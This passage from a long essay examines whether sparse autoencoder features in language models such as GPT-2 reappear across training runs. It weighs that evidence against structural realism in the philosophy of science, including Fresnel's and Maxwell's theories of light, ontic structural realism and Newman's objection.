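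Given these descriptions of an entry's parts, another language model picked the right entry out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions. A network could use Einstein as a single unit even if that unit's direction is close to a sum of others. The experiment shows that the entries can be divided further, but not which level the network works at. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and they are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists.

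### Clear explanations from untrained networks

A clear meaning may not be enough reason to trust an entry that another run missed. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model then described a sample of entries and used each description to predict which words in new text activated the entry.

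The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, but for the smallest models the trained version scored higher. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so that the vector did not identify the word. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that an SAE can find a direction that responds to "coffee" in a random network because the network still receives the same vector each time the word appears and transforms it in a consistent way. Entries from random networks tended to respond to just one or a few tokens, even in late layers, whereas those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens. A direction in a random network can therefore carry information about a word even though the network has not been trained to use it, so a good description of a feature does not by itself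 show that the network uses that feature.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE but not the language model. In one version, every dictionary direction had to stay close to its random starting direction. In others, either the directions or the encoder's weights were frozen at random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and ordinary ones scored 0.72. Two restricted dictionaries that started from different random directions would presumably have little in common, even if both scored well. Researchers therefore still need to check whether the same features return, even when an SAE does well on these tests.

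### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

We can't tell from an overall percentage of shared features whether every feature is a little unreliable or only some features are unreliable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, settled this by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 dictionary entries, of which 64 could be active at once. They trained every SAE on the same billion tokens in the same order, varying only the seed.

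The researchers chose one SAE as an anchor. For each of its entries, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained an entry with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. An entry with matches in 76 of them has a reappearance rate of 76/95, or 0.8. Unlike Paulo and Belrose, they allowed several anchor entries to match the same entry in another dictionary, but requiring unique matches gave almost identical results.

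The average rate was about 0.75, but rates varied more between entries than they would if each run missed features at random. If every entry had a 75 per cent chance of returning in each run, nearly all of them would have returned in 58 to 84 of the 95 runs. Instead, about 52 per cent of entries had a rate of at least 0.95, which Gerasimov and colleagues call stable, and 10 per cent had a rate of at most 0.05, which they call unstable.

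The researchers also removed some stable entries from the SAE's reconstruction and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones. Stable entries were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent, so the larger number of unstable entries more than made up for their lower frequency. Removing them still barely affected the reconstruction, and when the researchers put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2, its predictions of the next token became only modestly worse. Removing the stable entries did considerably more damage to both the reconstruction and the predictions.

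This is good evidence that stable entries carry most of what GPT-2 uses at that layer, at least as far as the SAE captures it. Because the researchers removed entries in groups, a particular unstable entry could still matter.

The descriptions of stable and unstable entries also differed. Unstable entries often responded to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable ones included entries for phrases of purpose, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable entries and 11 per cent of those of stable ones. From the descriptions alone, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 per cent of entries as stable or unstable, on a test with equal numbers of each.

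### The same region, divided differently

The unstable entries did not return individually, but as a group they occupied the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main axes of variation among the unstable directions in one run and used them to describe the unstable directions in another. They described those directions almost as well as the second run's own axes did.

Chance would produce some of this agreement. The unstable entries effectively occupied about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones, and a region covering 60 per cent of the dimensions contains on average 60 per cent of the squared length of a random direction. But the researchers compared the runs using different numbers of axes, and chance would not produce such close agreement with only a few axes. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable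 directions in one run worked about as well in others.

Two runs can find the same region but learn different features in it, as the plane with the three colours shows. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around the centre of the plane. One run might learn the red, green and blue arrows, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn arrows at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each set can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two arrows, so the sets are equally accurate and, on average, equally sparse. But each arrow is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other set, a similarity of 0.5, so by the usual rule none of the features has returned, even though both runs found the same plane.

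Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features pointed in general directions, and another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but entries for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. The experiment shows that crowding features into a few dimensions is enough to make them unstable, though, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that all of GPT-2's unstable entries arise this way.

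In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that the number of entries can also vary. They trained SAEs on points from a circle, and the SAEs covered it with four, eight or 24 directions, depending on how many entries were available. The larger dictionaries achieved a slightly lower training loss, but the extra directions don't mean that the circle had more features. The nine entries for DNA fragment length in the Pleiades model may be a similar case, since the activations there lay along a curve. However, the effect depends on the shape. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs gained little from extra entries.

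This is a problem for a realist about individual features, because nothing in the evenly filled plane makes one set of arrows the correct one. A structural realist might propose that what is real is the shared region rather than the individual features. That proposal is discussed in the next section.

### Design and data

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE designs with similar numbers of active entries. JumpReLU gives each entry its own threshold for becoming active, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active entries.

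| Design | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable design was the least accurate at reconstructing activations. A researcher can therefore get stable features by choosing a more restrictive tool, but those features may be no closer to what the network uses. Pooling features from several runs worked better. A dictionary built from the features that recurred most often, then trained a little further, had few unstable entries and reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary TopK dictionary.

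As the researchers increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable entries fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data while keeping the number of training steps the same. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The SAE trained on 5 million reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. But under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, only 2 per cent of its entries matched the reference, compared with 17 per cent for 25 million activations and 29 per cent for 50 million. These figures are for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK. For an SAE with a coefficient penalty, the share of matching entries rose from 28 to 47 per cent.

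At 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder still agreed on a partner for 67 per cent of the BatchTopK entries. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that recognisable counterparts appear before strong matches do, but their own examples make this doubtful. In one moderately similar pair, from the other type of SAE, one entry responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In two of their three examples, the matched entries also had the same position in both dictionaries. Since positions are arbitrary, the SAEs probably started from the same random weights, which could make the encoder and decoder agree on partners before the SAEs had learned the same features.

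Two entries might match in direction but do different things. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this on Pythia 70M by comparing when the entries were active, and found that matched entries responded to the same text. The median correlation between stable entries and their best matches was 0.90, compared with no more than 0.03 for the second-best matches.

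With 64 entries active at once, 64 per cent of the entries in this experiment returned in both of the other runs. With 256 active, almost none did, though most entries in those dictionaries had also stopped activating. Entries with close neighbours returned more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves directions more freedom to rotate. The result complicates the picture from the three arrows, because crowding within a dictionary evidently doesn't always mean that its entries are interchangeable.

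### What a missing feature could mean

An entry that fails to return may be a product of the tool, in which case the network has no feature for a realist to believe in. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few entries were stable, though many still received good descriptions. Stability, unlike the descriptions, could therefore distinguish the trained network from the random one.

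Alternatively, the feature may exist and the other runs may have missed it. A dictionary has a limited number of entries, and training can settle on many different solutions that no small change would improve. One run might use an entry for Supreme Court citations while another uses it for something equally rare. If so, more data should help, as it did for Ghosh and colleagues. But Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries matched each other less, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that even 10 billion tokens did not remove the instability, so a lack of data or space cannot be the whole explanation.

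The runs may instead have given equally good descriptions of the same thing, as with the two sets of arrows. In that case, the network contains something real, but there may be no fact about which directions are its features. No experiment could support the claim that the arrow at 60 degrees is a feature and the one at 0 degrees is not.

Unstable entries could have different explanations. To test which applies, researchers could insert an entry that appeared in only one run into another run's dictionary, as Leask and colleagues did with dictionaries of different sizes. If the reconstruction improves, the other run had missed some information; otherwise, the entry was probably redundant. Researchers would still need to remove the entry's direction from the model itself, with matched controls, to find out whether the network uses it.

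### When every run makes the same mistake

An entry can appear in every run and still be a by-product of the training objective. The yellow entry from the earlier example of colours would keep appearing because the sparsity penalty favours it whatever the seed, just as a scratched lens shows the same line on every slide.

All the runs may also miss the same features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the known features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. Someone who only compared the SAEs with one another could easily mistake their agreement about the common features for a complete account.

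Even a small shared choice, such as the random seed, can make runs agree. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers of those models, and Paulo and Belrose think that this success probably depended on the shared seed. The 96 runs on GPT-2 had different seeds, but they used the same data in the same order and relied on the same assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions. Lim and colleagues note that the shared order in their own study probably made the runs easier to match.

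A stable entry is therefore a better candidate for belief than an unstable one, but its return in 95 dictionaries is much weaker evidence than 95 independent observations would be. A closer parallel to the two microscopes would be an SAE entry that points the same way as a direction found without a dictionary, for example by comparing refused requests with accepted ones. The sparsity penalty could not easily explain that agreement, since the second method has none. Even this test could mislead if both methods used the same prompts. A feature the network really uses could also fail the test, because quite different directions can work about equally well, as Braun's steering vectors showed.

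## Can structure be real where single features are not?

Two runs of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find the same region of activation space but divide it into different features, as Gerasimov and colleagues found with GPT-2's unstable entries. A realist about individual features has little to believe in there, since none of those features appeared in both runs. A structural realist could believe in the region and the relations among the activations inside it, without treating either run's features as real. Philosophers developed this kind of realism for physics, where scientists have often kept an old theory's equations after they stopped believing in the things it described.

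### Fresnel's light and Maxwell's

In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel calculated how much light a glass surface reflects. He took light to be a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid that supposedly filled all of space. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane in which the rays travel, the reflected wave has this fraction of the incoming wave's amplitude:

sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*)

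Here *i* is the angle at which the light arrives and *r* the angle at which it continues through the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. If light reaches ordinary glass at 45°, *r* is about 28° and the fraction is 0.30. Energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the surface reflects about 9 per cent of the energy.

James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of the electromagnetic field leads to the same formula and the same 9 per cent. But in Fresnel's theory the amplitude is the distance that bits of ether move, whereas in Maxwell's it is the strength of a field. Physicists no longer believe that space contains an elastic solid that carries light.

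John Worrall built his 1989 case for structural realism on this example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) quotes his verdict that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content". Worrall advised realists to believe what a successful theory's equations imply about relations, but not its account of the things related. On this view, Fresnel's success is no miracle, because he had the relations right. The pessimistic induction counts against belief in the ether, which a structural realist would not have held.

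Some chemists built their theory around phlogiston, a substance they believed burning things gave off. Phlogiston doesn't exist, but the chemists had classed burning, breathing and the conversion of heated metals to powder as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse. Lavoisier kept this classification when he replaced phlogiston with oxygen.

Critics reply that scientists discard mathematical structure too. Structural realists answer that they expect only well-confirmed relations to survive, and often only as approximations within a limited range. Another worry is that scientists might keep old equations just to save work. Stemeroff (2022) explains that unless the shared structure shows that both theories represent the same reality, one could dismiss its survival as what Stathis Psillos calls "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice".

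That worry applies to SAEs as well, since two runs may agree about a region only because they share their data and the assumption of sparsity.

### What we can know and what there is

Worrall's advice leaves it unclear whether structure is all we can know or all there is. James Ladyman separated the two views in 1998. According to epistemic structural realism, things have natures of their own, but we can learn from science only how they are related. This was probably Worrall's own view. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Structure of the World* reports that he thought it reasonable to be agnostic about the non-structural parts of theories. Psillos objects that structure and nature are not separate in this way, because a full description of what an entity does and the laws it obeys is already a description of its nature.

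Ontic structural realism (OSR) holds that structure is fundamental, but its defenders disagree about what this implies for objects. Steven French takes the most radical position. In *Defending Eliminative Structuralism and a Whole Lot More (or Less)*, he argues that metaphysics should eliminate objects altogether, including everyday ones such as tables. He therefore has to explain why talk of electrons and tables works so well if neither exists.

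Esfeld and Lam (2006), in *Moderate structural realism about space-time*, accept that objects exist but deny that fundamental objects have any nature beyond their relations. If A is bigger than B and heavier than C, these relations distinguish A from both. They give neither objects nor relations priority, since neither could exist in the physical world without the other. They compare their view with holism about meaning, in which a belief gets its content from its place in a web of beliefs. Grindrod's account of SAE features, which places them in a network of similarities, has much the same form, though it concerns what features mean and not what the world is made of.

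Ladyman and Don Ross sound as radical as French in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. Konstantinou (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Relations*, quotes their slogan, "There are no things. Structure is all there is." But Ladyman and Ross also describe objects as practical devices that people use to find their way around a region of spacetime and to build approximate pictures of the world.

The structure they have in mind is modal, meaning it includes what would happen and what could not happen, as well as what does happen. Newton explained that the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth because gravity pulls on the Moon's slightly uneven shape. His explanation also covers what would happen if the Moon turned at a different rate, and physicists have kept both parts, although general relativity has replaced his theory of gravity. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman calls realism about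 modal structure a core commitment of OSR. This makes OSR more relevant to neural networks, because every steering experiment tests a claim about what the model would do if its activations were different.

### Relations with nothing to relate

The standard objection to eliminating objects is that relations need relata, the things they relate. If nothing is bigger than anything else, it is hard to see how the relation *bigger than* could be part of the physical world. Chakravartty's *Ontological Priority* opens with the passage in which Alice sees the Cheshire Cat's grin remain after the cat is gone.

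Esfeld and Lam allow that a follower of Plato could believe in relations as abstract entities that need no instances. But they say a physical relation has to hold between things. Without that requirement, they see no way to distinguish the structure of the physical world from mathematics. Ladyman and Ross write of what makes their structure physical, "That is a question we refuse to answer" (quoted in Konstantinou).

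Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, assess three replies on behalf of those who eliminate objects. The first is that the things related (the relata) are themselves structures. A football match relates two teams, a team is a set of relations among players, a player is an organisation of cells, and so on. This regress is a problem unless one accepts that it never ends, as Ladyman and Ross are willing to do.

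Another reply is that an object is just a bundle of relations. Frigg and Votsis think this raises the old difficulties about what holds a bundle together, but they do not find it incoherent. The view requires relations with a definite meaning, such as *larger than*, not just lists of which items go with which. Bare lists would also be open to an objection from the mathematician Max Newman, discussed in the next section.

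The mildest reply, from French and Décio Krause, is that objects exist but are not individuals. An account with a balance of £2 contains two pounds, but it makes no sense to ask which pound is which, or whether one of them is the pound that was there yesterday. French and Krause developed a non-standard set theory for such objects.

More recent defenders have responded to the objection that relations depend on relata, the things they relate. Bain (2013), in *Category-theoretic structure and radical ontic structural realism*, suggests that relations seem to depend on relata because philosophers define structures with set theory, which starts from a collection of members, and that category theory may avoid this. Votsis, in *Radical Ontic Structural Realism and Holistic Monism*, argues that the objection can be answered only by accepting a kind of monism, which treats the world as a single whole.

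None of these replies is needed for a neural network, because a researcher who gives up on the individual features in some region still has the activations. These are definite lists of numbers, and the distances and angles are relations among them.

### Two sets of directions for one region

GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. Suppose that two SAE runs each place four dictionary entries in the same four-dimensional region, and that we describe this region with four coordinates. The entries from the first run lie along the axes:

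(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

The second run gives:

(1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

The four vectors in each set are at right angles to one another. Every vector has length one, so the cosine similarity between a vector from the first run and one from the second is their dot product, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. At the usual threshold of 0.7, none of the first run's four features has a match in the second.

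Yet the two sets describe the same activations without error. The activation (3, 1, 0, 0) consists of the amounts 3, 1, 0 and 0 of the first run's entries, or 2, 1, 2 and 1 of the second's. Another activation, (1, 3, 0, 0), is 2, −1, 2 and −1 in the second set. (Most SAEs do not allow negative amounts, so a real dictionary would also need entries for the opposite directions, but these would not match between runs either.) The distance between the two activations is √8, or about 2.83, when calculated with either set.

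The agreement about the region is a real finding because the region has only four of the space's 768 dimensions. On average, only about half of one per cent (4/768) of a random direction's squared length lies inside a given four-dimensional region. If the activations had only four dimensions, any four independent directions would span the whole space, so agreement about the region would be guaranteed.

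The physicist Max Born thought that the sign of reality is always some structure that stays the same however we look at it. The region passes this test, and so do the distances and angles among the activations in it, but the eight directions do not. If the activations are spread evenly around the region, and the later layers treat every direction in it alike, nothing in the network gives us a reason to prefer one set of directions to the other.

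Ladyman and Ross's account of objects fits this situation much better than epistemic structural realism does. On their account, the entries are convenient devices for keeping track of activations in the region, and another set would work as well. This is close to Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activation space. Epistemic structural realism fits badly because it would imply that the network has four true features that we cannot identify, and a full list of what the network does would not include any such fact.

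### When sparsity breaks the tie

SAEs do not treat all descriptions alike, since they favour those that use few entries. In designs with a coefficient penalty, the cost of describing an activation is λ times the total size of the amounts. Which of the two sets wins depends on the activations:

| Activation | Amounts in first set | Amounts in second set | Total, first set | Total, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
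| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |

Training will favour the first set if most activations resemble the one in the top row, with a single large amount along one axis, and the second set if most activations lie along that set's directions. If the activations are spread evenly in all directions, the average penalty is the same for both sets. The sets can also tie when activations are sparse. As in the bottom row, any activation made of two axes in equal amounts has the same penalty in both sets and uses two entries in each.

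Breaking the tie also changes what a structural realist should believe. When most activations resemble the top row, the cloud of activations has arms along the four axes. The arms are part of the cloud's shape, and rotating the region would move them, so anyone who believes in the shape already believes in four special directions. Believing in structure differed sharply from believing in features only because the evenly spread cloud had so little structure.

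But the arms do not show that the network uses those four directions, because they could come from the inputs, as the yellow entry did when red and green kept occurring together. Suppose the next layer sets negative amounts along the axes to zero and passes on the rest. With the activation (3, 0, 0, 0), removing the first run's first entry leaves nothing. Removing the second run's first entry leaves (2.25, −0.75, −0.75, −0.75), which the layer turns into (2.25, 0, 0, 0). Removing the second run's entry therefore looks like a weaker version of removing the first run's, because the layer works with the axes. This result is better evidence that the first set is the network's own, because the SAE's sparsity penalty had no part in it.

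### Curves in activation space

Some researchers now describe representations as curved shapes rather than single directions. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* collects many examples, including loops for the months of the year in language models and a curved surface for colours in image models.

Goodfire's main demonstration uses a small model trained on a simulated car in a valley. Given the car's current state and a push to the left or right, the model predicts the next image. The researchers plotted its internal vectors for images with the car in different places, and the vectors formed a string-like shape, with neighbouring positions next to each other. They fitted a curve to the string and moved the activation along it, and the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activation in a straight line between two positions, it passed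 through regions where the predicted image became garbled. Some straight paths crossed another part of the string, and there the car jumped to the corresponding place.

A straight line fails for months arranged in a circle. If the twelve months are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1), the straight line from January to July runs through the centre, which is equally far from every month. Steering with a fixed direction works only over short distances. If an experimenter starts at January and moves at right angles to the radius by the length of one month's arc, about 0.52, the activation ends up 0.14 from February. Moving by three months' arc, about 1.57, takes it well outside the circle, closer to March than to the intended April.

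This resembles the way structure survives a change of theory in physics, which Worrall admired. A short piece of a curve is nearly straight, so a researcher who comes to think features are curves rather than directions can still explain why steering with directions often worked and when it should fail. A researcher who had believed only in the relations among nearby activations would not have to retract anything.

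SAEs handle such shapes awkwardly. Goodfire's researchers found a shape in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". They list 23 SAE entries that together reconstruct it. Many of the labels are about spelling, such as words beginning with "Hor", while others mention correlation or the sides of triangles. Goodfire describes the SAE as shattering the shape into pieces that look unrelated, with labels that wouldn't make a reader think of rhyme. But people supplied the rhyme label too, and unlike the car's curve, the rhyme shape has no reported steering test. Such a test is needed before concluding that the model uses the shape to find rhymes.

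An entity realist can accept curves, even though they are a problem for the claim that features are directions. In the model of the car, the researchers changed one quantity, the position along the string, and this had one effect. An entity realist could call that quantity a feature and say that the network stores it along a curve. The structural realist has a greater advantage where no single quantity stands out, as in the evenly spread region, or where a quantity matters only through its relations to others. A month's place on the loop matters only in relation to the other months, because rotating all twelve together changes every position but keeps their order.

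### What does not carry over from physics

OSR's defenders had reasons from physics to doubt that objects are fundamental, and those reasons do not apply to networks. Two electrons in the lowest orbit of an atom can be in a joint state in which their spins are opposite, although neither electron has a definite spin of its own. They share all their other properties, including where they are likely to be found. Either they are not individuals, or no experiment could detect what makes each one the particular electron it is. French and Michael Redhead set out this dilemma in 1988, and OSR offers a way to avoid it by treating the relation between the electrons as fundamental.

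The points of spacetime raise a similar problem. In general relativity, smoothly exchanging the properties of different points changes nothing observable, as long as the overall pattern stays the same. Insisting that each point has its own identity then seems to serve no purpose. Luty (2026), in *Moderate Ontic Structural Realism about the Nature of Spacetime*, examines the moderate response, which treats the points and the distance relations among them as equally fundamental.

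Unlike the two electrons, a network's weights can be picked out individually. Each one has a place in a file, and an engineer can change it without changing the others. Renumbering the neurons in a layer and rearranging the weights to match would leave the network's outputs the same, but an engineer could still access each neuron separately.

Ladyman and Ross define OSR as the view that the world's modal structure is fundamental, in the sense that it does not supervene on the intrinsic properties of a set of individuals. One class of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. The shared region, the string and the loop of months all supervene on the weights and inputs, because two copies of a model with identical weights, run on identical inputs, will have the same shapes in the same places. So the structure in a network is not fundamental relative to the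 network's parts. Ladyman and Ross would reply that the weights, and the chips that store them, are themselves structures. Even if they are right, that is a conclusion about physics, and it would hold whether or not SAEs ever returned the same features.

Philosophers have tried to extend OSR beyond physics. *Eliminating Objects Across the Sciences* (2015) explores whether biologists could do without objects, and acknowledges that the motivations in biology are very different. Ladyman and Ross treat the objects of all the sciences as patterns that meet a criterion, which a later section considers. Eliminating features would require a similar argument for networks. The evenly spread region supplies one for some features, but the stable entries in the GPT-2 experiment give no reason to think the argument covers all of them.

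OSR is also a much stronger position than agnosticism. An agnostic researcher who has seen the two sets of four directions might say she doesn't know whether the network uses one set, the other or neither. An ontic structural realist about the region would claim to know that there is nothing more specific than the region for the network to use. She would be taking a side on the encoding theory, and she could be wrong, for instance if the next layer turned out to use the axes. Interpretability researchers who suspend judgement on the encoding theory are therefore not ontic structural realists, even if they often talk about geometry and seldom about individual features.

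### Culcu's five papers

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified published papers under four positions to try to find out whether machine learning researchers hold structuralist views without saying so. In this scheme, structural realists think that structures exist in nature and that science discovers them, while structural idealists think that people construct structures and impose them on experience. Eliminative structuralists believe only in structures. Non-eliminative structuralists also believe in entities, but define them by their positions in abstract mathematical structures.

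Culcu classified each paper by asking up to three questions. Does the paper treat neurons, features and other components as things in their own right or only as nodes in a set of relations? Does it describe structure as discovered or as imposed by the network's design and training? If discovered, is the structure an empirical pattern or an abstract mathematical one? Culcu counted words such as "uncover" and "reveal" as evidence of discovery, and words such as "construct" and "design" as evidence of imposition. Culcu classified three of the five papers as structural idealist, one as eliminative, one as non-eliminative and none as structural realist.

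Five papers can establish very little. Even if 45 per cent of all the relevant papers were structural realist, a random sample of five would contain none about one time in twenty. This sample was also not random, because Culcu reduced 27 papers to ten and then to five, partly by choosing papers that a reader without specialised expertise could follow. Culcu classified the papers alone, so we don't know whether a second reader would have agreed. Culcu acknowledges all of this and says that it rules out statistical inference, but still concludes that machine learning has "overwhelmingly adopted" a pragmatic and instrumentalist outlook.

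The choice of papers also limits the result. The papers appeared between 2016 and 2020, before the work on superposition and SAEs. They cover the meaning of interpretability, surveys of methods, machine learning and realism, logical reasoning with networks, and explanations of reinforcement learning. Researchers who train dictionaries and steer models with them might hold quite different views.

The second question also conflates the claim that training and design produce a network's structure with the idealist claim that the structure exists only in our way of describing the network. A realist would separate these, because a structure produced by training and design is still real, just as a bridge designed by engineers is. One of Culcu's main pieces of evidence is a passage in which Zachary Lipton writes that people want interpretations to serve goals they cannot state formally. The passage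 is about why people want explanations, so someone who thinks that networks have a definite internal structure could agree with all of it.

The count of zero depends partly on the labels, too. French, one of the best-known structural realists, believes that only structures exist, but Culcu's scheme has a separate category for that belief. The paper classified as eliminative might be closer to French than to any opponent of realism. Goodfire's account of curved representations would probably count as structural realist even under Culcu's definitions, since Goodfire describes researchers discovering structure in networks and says that this structure reflects that of the world.

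## Is structure too easy to find?

A structural realist believes in the relations that a successful theory describes, and this belief has little content unless the relations could easily have been absent. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that if Russell was right, we know hardly more about that world than how many things it contains.

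Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they claim that a network has the same structure as some algorithm. Two studies from 2025 suggest that the conditions for such a claim can be very easy to meet.

### Newman's argument

According to Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Russell thought that when we hear notes of different pitches, their causes must also differ and form a series matching the series of pitches. On this view, we cannot know what quality puts the causes in that order. Newman compares our knowledge of the causes to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

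Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that a relation holds between members of the first system exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the second. For example, we can map a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although dots joined by lines are nothing like people who know each other.

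Now suppose that all we know about a collection *A* is that its members have a certain structure *W* under some relation or other. Newman's proof that this tells us almost nothing is short:

1. Draw *W* as a pattern of *n* dots joined by arrows, and let *A* be any collection of *n* things.
2. Pair each thing *x* in *A* with a different dot, *f*(*x*).
3. Define a relation *R* that holds from *x* to *y* exactly when an arrow runs from *f*(*x*) to *f*(*y*).
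4. *A* then has the structure *W* under *R*.

The proof assumes only that any set of pairs counts as a relation, which is the usual definition in mathematics and was Russell's own.

In a chain of four dots, arrows run from the first dot to the second, the second to the third and the third to the fourth. Any four things form the same chain under some relation. For a teapot, the Moon, a bus ticket and a giraffe, one such relation holds from the teapot to the Moon, from the Moon to the ticket, from the ticket to the giraffe, and between no other pairs. The four things can be put in 24 orders, so 24 different relations make them a chain, and other relations make them a circle or a star. If we are told only that some things form a chain of four under some relation, we learn only that there are four of them.

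The claim becomes informative once we name the relation, and Newman's objection then no longer applies. For example, four people form a chain under the relation *parent of* only if they come from four successive generations of a family, and almost no group of four people does.

Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, revived the objection in 1985 and applied it to a common way of stating structural realism, which replaces each of a theory's terms for unobservable things with a variable. "Electrons repel each other and leave tracks in cloud chambers" becomes "There is some kind of thing, and some relation, such that things of that kind stand in that relation to each other and leave tracks in cloud chambers." If the original theory is consistent and right about everything observable, the new sentence must be true if the world contains enough things.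 Demopoulos and Friedman conclude that, on Russell's view, "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", meaning questions about how many things there are. Someone who believes only the new sentence therefore believes little more than van Fraassen's constructive empiricist, who believes that the theory is right about what we can observe.

The objection doesn't apply to some claims about structure. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some suitable relations exist, so we know only how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the actual relations among things, which is a great deal to know even if we can't tell which thing is which. Agreement between two sparse autoencoders about a region of activation space is informative for a similar reason. It concerns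 distances and angles that anyone can calculate from the activations, and nobody chose these relations to make the autoencoders agree.

### Restricting the relations

Newman anticipated the obvious reply that the relation linking the teapot to the Moon is artificial, and that only real relations should count. Suppose we label the four objects with the numbers 1 to 4. The same pairs now stand in an ordinary relation, since the second object in each pair carries the next number after the first. Demopoulos and Friedman point out that whenever we can tell the members of a collection apart, we can copy an ordinary relation onto them from somewhere else.

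Russell might have asked for an *important* relation instead. But if several relations connect the same things and we know nothing else about them, we can't compare their importance. Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic, unanalysable quality of the world.

A more promising restriction is to count only natural or causal relations. Melia and Saatsi suggested this in 2006, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The teapot's relation to the Moon is not causal, because moving one has no effect on the other. But we must then know that a relation is causal as well as knowing its structure, and Russell had said that we know only structure. Demopoulos also objects that scientists make significant claims about relations that are not natural, and that we can understand a theory without first deciding which relations are natural.

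Melia and Saatsi preferred to add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the theory, rather than restrict the relations directly. Yudell (2010) argues in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* that these phrases help only if we also restrict the relations. Ladyman and Ross say that the problem does not arise for ontic structural realism, because they do not identify a relation with a set of pairs. They then need to explain what more a relation is.

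Russell may have had a simpler answer to Newman. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that he already held that we perceive some relations, which would tie the structure to experience without requiring stronger claims about the external world. Scholars disagree about how much he conceded. In *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, Landini (2018) thinks a crucial "not" is missing from the published text of Russell's letter to Newman.

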